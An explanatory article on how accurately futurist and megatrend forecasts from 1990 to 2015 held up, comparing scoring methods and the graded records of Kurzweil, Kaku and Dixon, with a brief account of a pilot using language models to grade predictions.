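# How well popular megatrend and futurist forecasts from 1990 to 2015 held up

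## The forecasts and how they are scored

Futurists are people whose main activity is publishing or selling views about the long-term future. Some write for the public, some advise companies and governments, and many do both. Their trade took its modern form in the 1960s. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. Kahn's biographer called it "the fundamental text" of futurology, according to the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The book listed 100 technology predictions for the end of the century, which Richard Albright scored in 2002. Such publications multiplied between 1990 and 2015, and many made predictions for 2010, 2020 or 2025.

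Trend books were the best-selling form of forecast. They often used the word "megatrend", meaning a large, slow change that reshapes many parts of society for a decade or more, such as the ageing of populations. John Naisbitt popularised the word with *Megatrends* in 1982, and he and Patricia Aburdene published a sequel, *Megatrends 2000*, in 1990. Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) and Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) are also trend books, though Dixon gave dates for his predictions far more often than Naisbitt did.

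Other forecasters gave dates for their predictions. Michio Kaku, an American physicist, interviewed more than 150 scientists for *Visions* (1997) and separated what they expected by 2020 from what they expected between 2050 and 2100. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The consultants Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines spent three years on a project for 18 large organisations, and their book *2025* (1997) rests on 107 assumptions about that year.

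Institutions also made forecasts. The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the heads of the American intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2015* in 2000 and later wrote outlooks for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the Davos meetings, surveyed executives and experts for *Deep Shift* (2015), asking when each of a list of changes would happen.

All of these works contain forecasts, which are claims that something will happen, or probably will, by some time. "Prediction" ordinarily means the same. A scenario is a story about one possible future, which its author does not claim will happen. Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote a famous one for *Wired* in 1997, "The Long Boom", about worldwide prosperity lasting until 2020. Grading a scenario as a forecast misrepresents what its author claimed. The two often appear in the same publication. *Global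 Trends 2015* contains both flat statements about population and four alternative futures for the world, so a grader has to decide page by page whether a passage is a forecast or a scenario.

### The case against marking

Many futurists think that scoring forecasts for accuracy misses the point. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (Hines 2009) gives the fullest statement of that view. Hines, who co-wrote *2025*, reserves the word "prediction" for a yes-or-no statement with a date. He writes that futurists prefer forecasts, which are statements about how likely something is within some period. When clients ask about the profession's track record, he says, futurists usually start by steering them away from the question, replying that the future is too complex to get right and that the purpose of a forecast is to make people think and act differently. He adds that futurists rarely have a good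 answer for practical reasons too. They often produce a forecast as only one of several possibilities, the client frequently owns it and keeps it private, and by the time it falls due the client has long since acted on it or ignored it. Hines thinks even a correct forecast can be useless, because it "might just get filed away, spurring no action."

Hines is partly right that a forecast can be useful without coming true, as when a drought warning leads a city to build a reservoir and the drought never comes. But the city builds the reservoir because it thinks drought fairly likely, and if futurists' claims were no more likely to come true than anyone else's inventions, clients would have no reason to pay for them. This kind of usefulness therefore depends on accuracy more than Hines allows. His own clients seem to have agreed. He reports that they tend to listen to this argument and then ask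 for the track record anyway, and the sponsors of the *2025* project, who had research budgets to allocate, insisted that the team "take our best shot". Hines later scored all 107 statements.

His distinction between predictions and forecasts is also hard to find in the books, since it depends on a stated likelihood. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy could learn from, and found that most forecasters gave little or no indication of how confident they were. The few who did used words such as "possibly" or "likely", which readers interpret very differently.

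### Ten invented claims

A forecast can be scored only if its content and date are definite enough for two readers to agree whether it came true. Muehlhauser contrasts two examples. A 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 can be checked against population figures. A 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to score, because the result depends on how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Even a precise forecast can be impossible to score if nobody collected the right numbers. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000, but the researchers who tried to check it found sources with figures for other years and none for 2000.

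This affects broad outlooks most. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, the engineer Carie Mullins and her team tried to draw as many forecasts as possible from each of 16 documents. They ended up with 76 verified claims from a 1979 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but only one from *Global Trends 2015*.

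Graders usually summarize a set of scoreable claims by the hit rate, the share of scored claims they judge to have come true. This rate depends heavily on choices that the percentage alone doesn't show. Suppose that in 1999 a futurist in an imaginary country publishes ten claims about 2009, and events turn out as follows.

| Claim for 2009 | Year it came true | Timing error (years) | True by end of 2009? | Within 30% window? |
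|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A second mobile phone network opens | 2001 | −8 | Yes | No |
| 2. The population passes 20 million | 2007 | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A new laptop costs less than a month's average wage | 2008 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Schools, libraries and clinics are all online | 2009 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Citizens can renew a passport online | 2010 | +1 | No | Yes |
| 6. Half of homes have broadband | 2011 | +2 | No | Yes |
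| 7. Insurers charge drivers by the mile | 2012 | +3 | No | Yes |
| 8. Video calls are common | 2014 | +5 | No | No |
| 9. Driverless buses carry passengers on public roads | 2019 | +10 | No | No |
| 10. Home working has ended the rush hour | Not yet | None | No | No |

A strict grader checks only whether each claim was true by the end of 2009. Claims 1 to 4 pass, so the hit rate is 40%.

### How late is too late

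Mullins uses a looser rule. She allows an error of 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the target year. If *m* is the year in which the forecaster spoke, *f* the year named in the forecast and *a* the year in which the event happened, the claim succeeds when

|*a* − *f*| ≤ 0.3 × (*f* − *m*).

She gives the example of a forecast made in 1990 for 2000, which succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, she uses that range instead. The ten invented claims also look ten years ahead, so they get the same three-year allowance, and the window runs from 2006 to 2012. Claims 5, 6 and 7 now pass. Claim 1 fails because the second phone network opened eight years before the forecast date, and a forecast that puts something ten years away when it is two years away also misinforms its reader. The hit rate rises to 60%.

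The allowance is 30% of the time between a forecast and its target date, so a claim made in 1999 about 2029 would get nine years of leeway on either side. Whether a thirty-year forecast should get three times the leeway of a ten-year one is a judgment call. Mullins describes the 30% figure as subjective, and she reran her tests with allowances from zero to 100%.

Armstrong (2013) used a different cutoff in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He recruited volunteers to judge Kurzweil's claims for 2009 and told them to count anything true by 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had squeezed many of his expectations into a ten-year format. Allowing two extra years would also give the invented futurist 60%, but for a different set of claims, with claim 1 added back and claim 7 removed.

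In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, a review of his own record, Kurzweil (2010) counts predictions as "essentially correct" if he expects them to come true within a year or two. He argues that his book assigned its predictions to decades, not single years. He illustrates this with his bet that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, by 2029. If one first passes in 2033, he loses the money, but he suggests that his picture of the future would still be more accurate than that of his opponent, who thinks the feat is centuries away if it is possible at all. This is a good argument against that opponent, but it is much less helpful to anyone who had to decide when to build, buy or invest, since Kurzweil explains in the same essay that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong.

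The timing error measures how far off a forecast was, which a verdict of true or false does not. It is the year the event happened minus the year forecast, or *a* − *f*, so a positive number means the forecast was too early. In the invented set, the nine events that happened have an average timing error of +1.1 years, which makes the forecasts look slightly early. Without the phone network, the only event that happened much earlier than forecast, the average is +2.3 years. The average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, is 3.6 years. These figures all leave out claim 10, the worst failure on the list, because its event has not happened and so has no year.

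Large negative errors can also be a sign that the grader has misread the claim. One forecast in Mullins's set, from a 1964 survey of experts, was that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka entered service in 1942, so the timing error was −42 years. Her researchers suspected that the experts meant something else, and she excluded the item from the statistics as an outlier.

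### Splitting, vague words and partial truth

To score a futurist's forecasts, someone first has to divide the prose into separate predictions, and the resulting counts can differ widely. For Kurzweil's claims for 2009, IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces a self-assessment in which he counted 108 predictions. He counted 147 in a 2010 essay, and Armstrong divided the same material into 172 statements. Kurzweil's hit rate of 86% and the much lower rates from outside graders are therefore percentages of different totals.

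Under Mullins's rule, a sentence that makes two claims counts as two forecasts. If the imaginary country connected its schools and libraries in 2008 and its clinics in 2009, splitting claim 4 turns one success into three. This raises the strict hit rate from 40% (4 of 10) to 50% (6 of 12) and the windowed rate from 60% to 67%. Splitting can also lower the hit rate. Under Armstrong's instructions, a forecast of a terrorist attack on a certain day with 4,006 deaths becomes two items, and the second is false unless the death toll is right.

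Vague words give even more latitude. Claim 8 depends on the meaning of "common". If it means that most adults make a video call every month, the claim came true in 2014. If it means that one adult in ten does, the year might be 2008, which would raise the strict rate to 50% and the windowed rate to 70%. Mullins fixes such meanings in advance. She defines "several" as four to ten, "significant" as more than 15%, "substantial" as more than 30% and "soon" as one to five years. She treats "will", "should" and "likely" all as predictions that the thing will happen. She discards sentences with "may", "could" or "perhaps" because she counts them as predicting nothing. These definitions are arbitrary, but she applies the same ones to every forecaster.

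Armstrong let his volunteers interpret the forecasts, but told them to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and to give no benefit of the doubt, because in hindsight an ambiguous phrase always seems to have meant whatever happened. Kurzweil's scoring of his own forecasts illustrates the problem. He had written that by 2009 people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he judges this correct, citing iPods that people clip to a blouse and a jacket with hidden pockets for gadgets. A reader in 1999 would surely have pictured something else. Hines, after struggling with "widespread" and "commonplace" in his own forecasts, concluded that forecasters should define such terms when they make the forecast.

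Some claims are nearly true, such as Mullins's example of a forecast that solar cells would reach 40% efficiency by 2005, when the real figure was 36%. She records the degree of success separately from the verdict. Armstrong used a five-point scale running from "true" through "weakly true" and "cannot decide" to "false", which leaves open how much a near miss counts until someone has to add up the answers. If 45% of the imaginary country's homes had broadband in 2009, claim 6 might earn half a mark, and the strict rate would be 45%. Exact dates cause the same problem. Under the instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's later exercise with 105 statements, a forecast of a pandemic in 2018 is false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" is true or weakly true.

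### Which forecasts get marked

The choice of which claims to mark matters more than any of these rules. The invented futurist's publisher could print only claims 1 to 4 on the next book jacket and advertise a perfect record, while a journalist could write a funny article about claims 8, 9 and 10. Both kinds of selection happen. Hines complains of reporters who collect failures such as the flying car and the paperless office, and Kurzweil complains of a critic who listed five of his false predictions and only three accurate ones. Neither complaint is unreasonable. Marking every claim in a book removes this problem, but the choice of book can still bias the result, because people remember authors who got something famously right.

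Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, tried to avoid this problem by picking the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose fame clearly did not depend on their having been right. Mullins's client chose the documents she assessed, partly for their analytical rigour, so her sample probably shows careful institutional forecasting near its best. Her team could check only 435 of the 761 claims it had accepted as assessable, because it lacked time or good data for the others. Nobody knows whether those would have done better or worse.

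### Capability, adoption and consequence

Claims about technology come in three types, and a single hit rate for a whole book mixes them together. A capability claim is about what a technology will be able to do or what it will cost. An adoption claim is about how many people or firms will use it. A consequence claim is about how that use will affect jobs, politics or daily life.

"Flying cars will exist by 2010" is a capability claim, and Mullins treats it as true because engineers had built such machines by then. "Flying cars will be commonplace by 2010" is an adoption claim, which was false in 2010 and still false when she wrote in 2018. "Flying cars will have emptied the motorways by 2010" would be a consequence claim, which depends on much more than the other two. The machine has to work, many people have to buy it, and they then have to behave as the forecaster supposes, when they might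 instead travel more and leave the roads as full as before. In the invented list, the laptop price is a capability claim, the broadband figure is an adoption claim, and the end of the rush hour is a consequence claim.

Consequence claims are also the hardest to score, because a grader has to show both that the change happened and that the technology caused it. Mullins excludes any forecast of the form "because of X, Y will happen" as impossible to verify. Her documents contained few such sentences, so this excluded little. Applying the same rule to a trend book would remove a good part of the text, quite possibly the part that most readers bought it for.

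### Hits and difficulty

Claims 1 and 2 in the invented list would have been easy to make if, by 1999, the government had already licensed the second phone network and the population was 19.5 million and growing every year. Excluding both lowers the strict hit rate from 40% to 25% (2 out of 8) but raises the windowed rate slightly, to 63%, because claim 1 had failed that test. Across these scoring variations, the same ten claims, judged against the same events, have scored from 25% to 70%.

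Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, because much of what looks obvious afterwards did not look obvious beforehand. "Computers will get faster" therefore counts as much as any other true prediction, and forecasters can raise their scores by adding safe statements. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that world population will be above 5 billion in ten years. He points out that, for the same reason, one cannot fairly compare the accuracy of people who forecast different things. Weather forecasters score better than people who forecast new social movements, but that doesn't show they are better at forecasting. Stated probabilities would help a little, but the futurists seldom gave them. Being right half the time is a respectable result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for someone who claimed 90%.

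A grader needs a baseline, the score that a simple method would have got on the same questions. The simplest method is a random guess. Mullins assumes that each event was equally likely to fall in any one of 59 years, the sum of the longest forecast in her data (36 years) and the largest timing error she kept (23 years). Her 30% allowance gives a ten-year forecast a window of seven years, counting the target year, so a guess succeeds 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. Longer forecasts have wider windows, and the average over all lengths is 21%. About 35% of the forecasts in her study succeeded. The average for guessing would be 8% with an allowance of 10% and 60% with an allowance of 100%, so a hit rate can't be interpreted without knowing the window.

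That baseline is easy to beat, because no informed person in 1999 would have spread the chance of the population passing 20 million evenly over six decades. Muehlhauser suggests a tougher baseline, either a straight line through the past data, where data exist, or a poll of generally educated people taken at the time of the forecast. A straight line would have got claim 2 right. Driverless buses had no past trend to extend in 1999, and nobody ran a poll on most of the futurists' claims, so the grader has to judge from memory how surprising a statement would have sounded ten or twenty years earlier.

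## Predictions scored one by one: Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon

Ray Kurzweil puts the hit rate of his predictions at 86%. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded a number of well-known futurists in 2022, puts it at 7%. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong gave scores in between. Some of the gap comes from how loosely or strictly the predictions were scored, but a good part comes from Kurzweil and Luu grading different sets of claims.

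Kurzweil's 86% covers what he wrote about 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, repeated the figure in a later article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu graded the version of that list that was online when the article appeared. Wikipedia's editors had compressed Kurzweil's prose into bullet points, the earliest about 1985 and most of them about 2019. Kurzweil finished his count in 2010, so it could not have included the 2019 claims, and Luu's 7% does not directly refute his 86%.

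### Kurzweil's own marking

Kurzweil marks 115 (78%) of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. The 86% figure combines the first two groups. In the earlier count of 108 predictions that IEEE Spectrum printed, he marked 89 entirely correct, 13 nearly correct, 3 partially correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 wrong. He said the wrong one had been tongue in cheek.

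Kurzweil gives a reason for each verdict in the longer review. He often counts a technology as in use if someone makes it. For example, he marks the claim about computer displays built into eyeglasses correct because several companies made such displays and some US Army units had them. He also defines some terms broadly, saying that most portable computers have no keyboard because music players, cameras and game players are portable computers. He marks the claim that people have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct" because a phone, a camera, a headset, a laptop and a printer each contain at least one processor, and he counts every core of a multi-core chip as a separate computer.

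Kurzweil has a point about the keyboards. The passage in his book concerns devices that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, so quoting only the words "portable computers" makes the claim sound worse than it was. His prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009 is harder to defend. He marks it correct, mainly because of image sensors and similar parts. IEEE Spectrum called the chips a niche product and cited a market survey that expected them to reach about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market, by 2015. Kurzweil's own review cites a similar 6% projection. Chips that were expected to reach only 6% of the non-memory market by 2015 were not in common use in 2009 in any ordinary sense.

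The predictions Kurzweil rated "essentially correct" were mostly late. He forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it up in 2012, so he treats the forecast as off by a few years. It would also count as correct under Mullins's 30% window, but only narrowly.

### Armstrong's two panels

Nine of Armstrong's volunteers each judged as many as they liked of 172 statements about 2009 from the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that 42% of their verdicts were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. The hit rates differed by 12 percentage points even though both groups judged the same material on the same five-point scale.

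The first group's coverage was also thin. Luu counted 506 judgments in the raw data, about three per statement, and only one person rated all 172 statements. So 30% and 42% are best read as the ends of a range, and a third group's result might well have fallen outside it.

Some of the predictions marked true were easy to get right. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but then wondered whether the second deserved to count as a hit. Armstrong nonetheless judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, because he thought even a 30% hit rate was much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he replied that it was a subjective impression, as the predictions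 were too varied to give a base rate. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) went a little further in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calling the predictions surprisingly good while still faulting Kurzweil's self-assessment.

Armstrong had far more graders for the 2019 predictions, which he split into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who volunteered, 34 sent in verdicts, and 24 of those judged every statement. This gave him 3,078 judgments, or about 29 per statement. The instructions for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore COVID-19. The pandemic had just moved much teaching and many meetings online, which made some of Kurzweil's claims about remote learning look better for reasons he had not foreseen.

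According to Slashdot, a technology news site, the verdicts fell out like this:

| Verdict | Share of 3,078 judgments |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Volunteers rated 24% of Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts true or weakly true, against 42% or 30% of his ten-year forecasts, depending on which group rated them. The twenty-year forecasts were probably worse, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the volunteers were different people and Armstrong had let the earlier ones count anything true by 2011, which he did not allow the second time. Compared with the rating from the harsher Youtopia group, the hit rate fell by only six points, half the gap between the two groups' ratings of the 2009 forecasts.

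The graders agreed with each other moderately well. Armstrong scored "true" as 1 and "false" as 5 and calculated the standard deviation of the marks for each statement. This would be 0 if everybody gave the same mark and 2 if half said true and half said false. The average was 0.97. Graders disagreed most (1.7) about a claim that computation is everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer is rarely an issue. They disagreed second most (1.6) about the claim that electronic devices have fully replaced rotating memories such as hard disks. Armstrong thought this was simply false, and the word "fully" seems to make it so, but a fair number of graders marked it true, perhaps because they were thinking of their own laptops.

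Luu considers the 12% figure nonsensical because it pools all the verdicts when graders could skip any statement they liked. He prefers to average the marks for each statement, which leaves only 3 of the 105 rounding to "true" and 32 to "false". As he acknowledges, his objection about skipping is stronger for 2009 than for 2019. In 2019 the volunteers returned 86% of the judgments needed for 34 complete sets.

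Averaging pulls any contested statement towards the middle of the scale. If 29 graders call a statement true and 5 call it false, the mean mark is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". As a result, 70 of the 105 statements end up neither true nor false, and a 3% score on this method is not comparable with hit rates based on one person's verdicts. The 12% is how often a random member of the panel would call a random statement true, not the share of statements that came true.

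### Five failures about virtual reality

All the graders agreed on five of the 105 statements, and marked all five false. Two of these were that phone calls routinely include high-resolution three-dimensional images, projected through displays in front of the eyes, and that people can be fooled about whether someone is physically present or only projected. The other three concerned touch. Kurzweil expected an all-enveloping artificial sense of touch to be widely available and fully convincing by 2019. He expected it to be popular for medical examinations and for sex, with real or simulated partners. He also expected people to often prefer it when a human partner was nearby.

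Splitting the passage gave Kurzweil five failures for what was nearly one mistake. He predicted a convincing sense of touch, and his claims about adoption, which covered popularity and preference, depended on that capability. When it failed to arrive, those claims had to fail too.

Kurzweil had already made this mistake in a 2005 talk, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, when he said that by 2010 devices would write images directly to the retina and provide full-immersion virtual reality. His review of his predictions for 2009 includes a weaker claim, that most people would store early-stage virtual reality environments on their own computers. He marks it correct, citing the Nintendo Wii and Microsoft's Kinect, which let people play video games with body movements.

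Other futurists made similar forecasts about virtual reality. Michio Kaku, who called Kurzweil's forecasts preposterous, expected it to be an integral part of the world by 2020, with full-body suits, and expected scientists to rely on exploring simulations inside it. Patrick Dixon, writing in 1998, expected engineers to do all complex prototyping in virtual reality by 2000, and expected it to dominate arcades and theme parks by 2010. None of this happened on time. The agreement among the three authors was probably weak evidence, since they were all writing amid the same excitement about headsets.

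### Luu's strict reading

Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing his own targets. Several people on it gave him little to grade. For example, the physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote mostly about 2081, and Naisbitt was too vague. Luu ended up with usable percentages for three authors from this list, Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon.

Luu reads each claim as written and counts near misses as wrong. If a sentence joins two claims with "and", both have to be true. Like Mullins, he leaves out anything that "may" happen. He is generous in one respect, since he counts a forecast as correct even if it came true for a reason other than the author's. By these rules, Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7 of 62 (11%) with the claims that Luu left out but considers arguable.

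Luu argues that a low hit rate is respectable only if the correct predictions are bold, and Kurzweil's tended to be dull. His two examples are Kurzweil's predictions that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people, would be in wide use by 2019. Implant numbers were already growing steadily when Kurzweil wrote. Luu admits that the Wikipedia list leaves a lot out. It omits a bad miss, the forecast that remaining life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year by about 2011. It also omits a correct forecast from 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997.

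Single claims best show how a grader's strictness affects the verdict. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and the occasional keyboard would communicate by short-range wireless. He marks this correct, noting that he never said cables had fully disappeared. Armstrong graded ten predictions himself before recruiting anyone, and he rated this one "weakly true" although he was sitting in an office full of cables. Luu marks it wrong because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. The three hardly disagree about the facts, but "disappearing" can describe a decline that has just begun or one that is nearly over, and each grader has to choose between those meanings.

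Kurzweil also expected people to create most text by dictation in 2009. He marks this "partially correct", conceding that most text was not dictated but pointing to a dictation app that became popular on the iPhone that December. Armstrong marks it false because keyboards were everywhere and the software still made more errors than human transcribers. It is also false under Luu's rule, which would require an actual majority. Kurzweil does not count partially correct predictions towards his 86%, so the disagreement on this item is smaller than the labels suggest.

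The two outside graders, Armstrong's panel and Luu, also contradict each other. The 2019 panel gave its best average mark for accuracy, 1.3, to the statement that a human underclass continues to be an issue. The second-best mark, 1.4, went to the statement that people try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, but that privacy remains a major political and social issue because databases store practically everyone's every move. Armstrong argues that neither statement was obvious, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes.

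In the Wikipedia list's entry on the underclass, its basic needs are met. Luu marks this false, even for some rich countries. The privacy entry includes a claim that cameras and other monitors cover public places and workplaces everywhere and record all actions permanently. Luu marks the whole entry false because this was true only of some public spaces in some countries. The panel's two best items were on the same subjects but were worded differently, so neither grader made an error. A prediction that an old problem will persist is much safer than one about how governments will deal with it.

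Nobody but Kurzweil puts his hit rate for either 2009 or 2019 above 50%. For the 2009 claims, about a third is probably the best estimate the evidence allows. For the 2019 claims, the rate was a quarter or less as of 2019. Those scores should rise with time, because most claims about technology stay true once they come true. In 2020 a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted that several of the software claims, such as live captions and translation apps that work in conversation, had come true only in the previous few years, while carbon nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving. Kurzweil's AI forecasts in particular look better in 2026 than they did when Luu wrote.

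### Kaku and Dixon

Kaku believed he had avoided the usual faults of futurists. He wrote that *Visions* reported an emerging consensus among scientists, while most forecasts reflected one person's eccentric view, and that physicists had a particularly good record. Luu gives him 3%, or 6% with full credit for one claim that got half a mark, which implies that Luu scored only about 17 claims and gave credit to just one. Luu stopped around the middle of the book and set aside many "may" statements. The sample is so small that the percentage is unreliable, but the misses were clear. Kaku expected commodity prices to fall 60% between 1997 and 2020, and the index Luu checked had risen. He expected a microprocessor to cost a cent in 2010 and a tenth of a cent in 2020. Luu counted all the forecasts that depended on such cheap chips as a single failure, which if anything raised the score.

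Several near misses got the direction of change right. Kaku wrote that "we will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back". Luu marks this as wrong because the context implies that everyone would do it, but he calls the direction pretty good. *Visions* was more useful for a general picture of 2020 than its 3% score suggests, but not for setting a budget.

Dixon's *Futurewise* promises more than 500 expectations. Luu graded the introduction and first main chapter, and reports 8 hits out of 79, or 10%. However, he marks at least ten claims "yes" in his item list, which would make the rate about 13%. He skimmed the remaining chapters and thought they were no better. He still rates Dixon's broad picture of the future above that of anyone else on the Wikipedia list.

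Some of Dixon's predictions were clearly correct. He expected people to use mobile phones almost everywhere they then used landlines, and home workers to back up their data online. Others were only technically correct. He forecast that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. Luu counts this as correct because it was true in 2020, but notes that it had become true long before. Under Mullins's rule, it would fail for being far too late.

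The failed predictions tend to be specific and set for early dates. Scanners in rubbish bins were supposed to reorder food as households used it up by 2000. By 2005, homes in rich countries were supposed to have several phone lines each, and people were supposed to be using paper-thin display sheets. Speech recognition was supposed to make typing obsolete by 2008 except where silence was necessary, a mistake Kurzweil also made. Untraceable online transactions were supposed to end income tax as people knew it by 2020. Several of these predictions looked only two to seven years ahead, so a long time horizon cannot excuse them.

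The ranking of the three forecasters deserves little weight, because two more hits would have brought Kurzweil level with Dixon's reported 10%, and Kaku's score depends on a single half-mark. But on a strict reading, all three were wrong about most of their definite predictions.

### Does knowing the subject help?

Since every futurist he could score had done badly, Luu picked a contrast group from memory, which he admits could introduce quite a few biases. The group includes Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google, who in 2004 wrote nine scoreable predictions about computing, mostly for the following five to ten years. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 on a strict reading and 7 or 8 for getting the direction right. It also includes the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, and a group of Microsoft executives, including Bill Gates and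 Nathan Myhrvold, whose memos from the 1990s became public through the legal case against the company. The memos give no dates to score, but Luu thinks their picture of the future was about as accurate as Yegge's and more ambitious. For instance, the executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system.

He concludes from this that forecasters who apply one or two big ideas to every subject, with only superficial knowledge of each subject, do badly even when the big idea is sound. He thinks forecasters do better when they know a subject in detail and study their own errors.

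The items support the first half well. Dixon correctly saw that phone calls were getting cheaper, but he concluded that phone companies would stop tracking individual calls because the tracking would cost more than the calls. The record of a call is tiny compared with the call itself, and he also forecast very cheap storage, so by his own assumptions the tracking would cost almost nothing. Kaku used "quantum" in a similar way, expecting microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 because they were not quantum devices, and fibre optics to survive because they were. Luu's agreement with the psychologist Philip Tetlock is also some evidence, since Luu wrote nearly all of his essay before reading Tetlock's *Superforecasting*, which found from quite different data, on political and economic questions, that people with one big idea forecast poorly.

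The second half of Luu's explanation fits Kurzweil's dictation forecasts less well. Kurzweil had founded companies to build speech recognition systems, including one in the early 1980s to make a voice-activated typewriter. According to Luu's list, he expected such a machine by 1985, which Luu marks as a miss by decades. Kurzweil's understanding of speech recognition went well beyond buzzwords, but his dates for it were still far too early. His faith in accelerating progress may have overridden what he knew, and if so, detailed knowledge doesn't protect a forecaster who also has a big idea.

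The choice of insiders matters even more. Luu himself gives a counterexample in Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, who said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Ballmer had access to information as good as Gates had had a decade earlier. Luu also remarks that the leaders of Novell, IBM, AT&T and Sun saw the future of computing less clearly than Microsoft's did, and they too knew the industry well. A fair test would draw insiders from a list, as Luu drew his futurists, and grade all of them. Looking only at insiders who turned out right can show that knowledge is common among successful forecasters, but it was just as common among their failed competitors.

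The tasks also differed, since Yegge made predictions about software five or ten years ahead, while Dixon covered tax, fashion, medicine and phones. Luu responds that futurists' short-range predictions are not close to 50% accurate either, and Dixon's record for 2000 to 2005 supports this. Caplan instead waits for someone to make an extreme claim and bets against it. This gives him an excellent record but, as Luu says, can never reveal a large change before it is nearly certain.

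Evidence from AI does not settle whether experts predict better than non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues reported that the two groups gave indistinguishable predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. That finding came from a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The finding therefore can't be used against Luu, but the correction alone does not establish that experts did better.

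Luu's explanation holds up only in a narrower form than he gives it, but it is still useful. Tetlock's good forecasters mostly worked outside their own expertise, but like Yegge and Gates, they dug into the particular question, including the reasons a trend might stop. Luu says a chip engineer asked in 1999 about future computer speeds would have expressed serious doubts, because lecturers were already teaching undergraduates about the coming limits.

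### Grading by language model

Luu, one of the more patient graders, gave up on *Visions* halfway and graded only the opening of *Futurewise*. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, which took about eight person-weeks. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a pilot at Sage, a forecasting organisation, that tested whether a language model could do part of this work.

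Spicer gave the model a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb's researchers had already graded. The model had to extract the predictions about technology and score each one on Arb's scale of 2 for clearly right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss and 0 for clearly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted from 6 to 17 predictions on different runs. The company's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, was steadier, at 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reports as representative, the model found 15 predictions where Arb had found 14. Some of these split a single Arb prediction into parts, and together the 15 matched 10 of Arb's 14. The model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the human graders did.

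Of the four predictions the model missed, two were about birth rates and policies to reduce them. Spicer suspects the model left these out as unrelated to technology. The other two were about a space station and a return to the moon. He thinks the model merged them into broader predictions about space, which is another instance of the splitting problem.

Ten predictions are a small sample, and with seven matches the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 35% to over 90%. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, because the model was usually harsher, so he was partly testing the instructions on the same material he had used to adjust them. He expects that more examples would raise agreement to around 90%, which seems quite likely with the far stronger models of 2026.

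Agreement with Arb, however, shows only that a model can learn Arb's standards. Luu thinks those standards are too lenient and says he would have rejected several claims Arb marked clearly right, including one that was a string of questions about computers in sport. A model can probably learn Luu's standards too. It would then be useful for applying both sets of standards to every sentence of *Visions* and *Futurewise*, which no human grader has done.

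## A 1990s set of 107 forecasts for the year 2025

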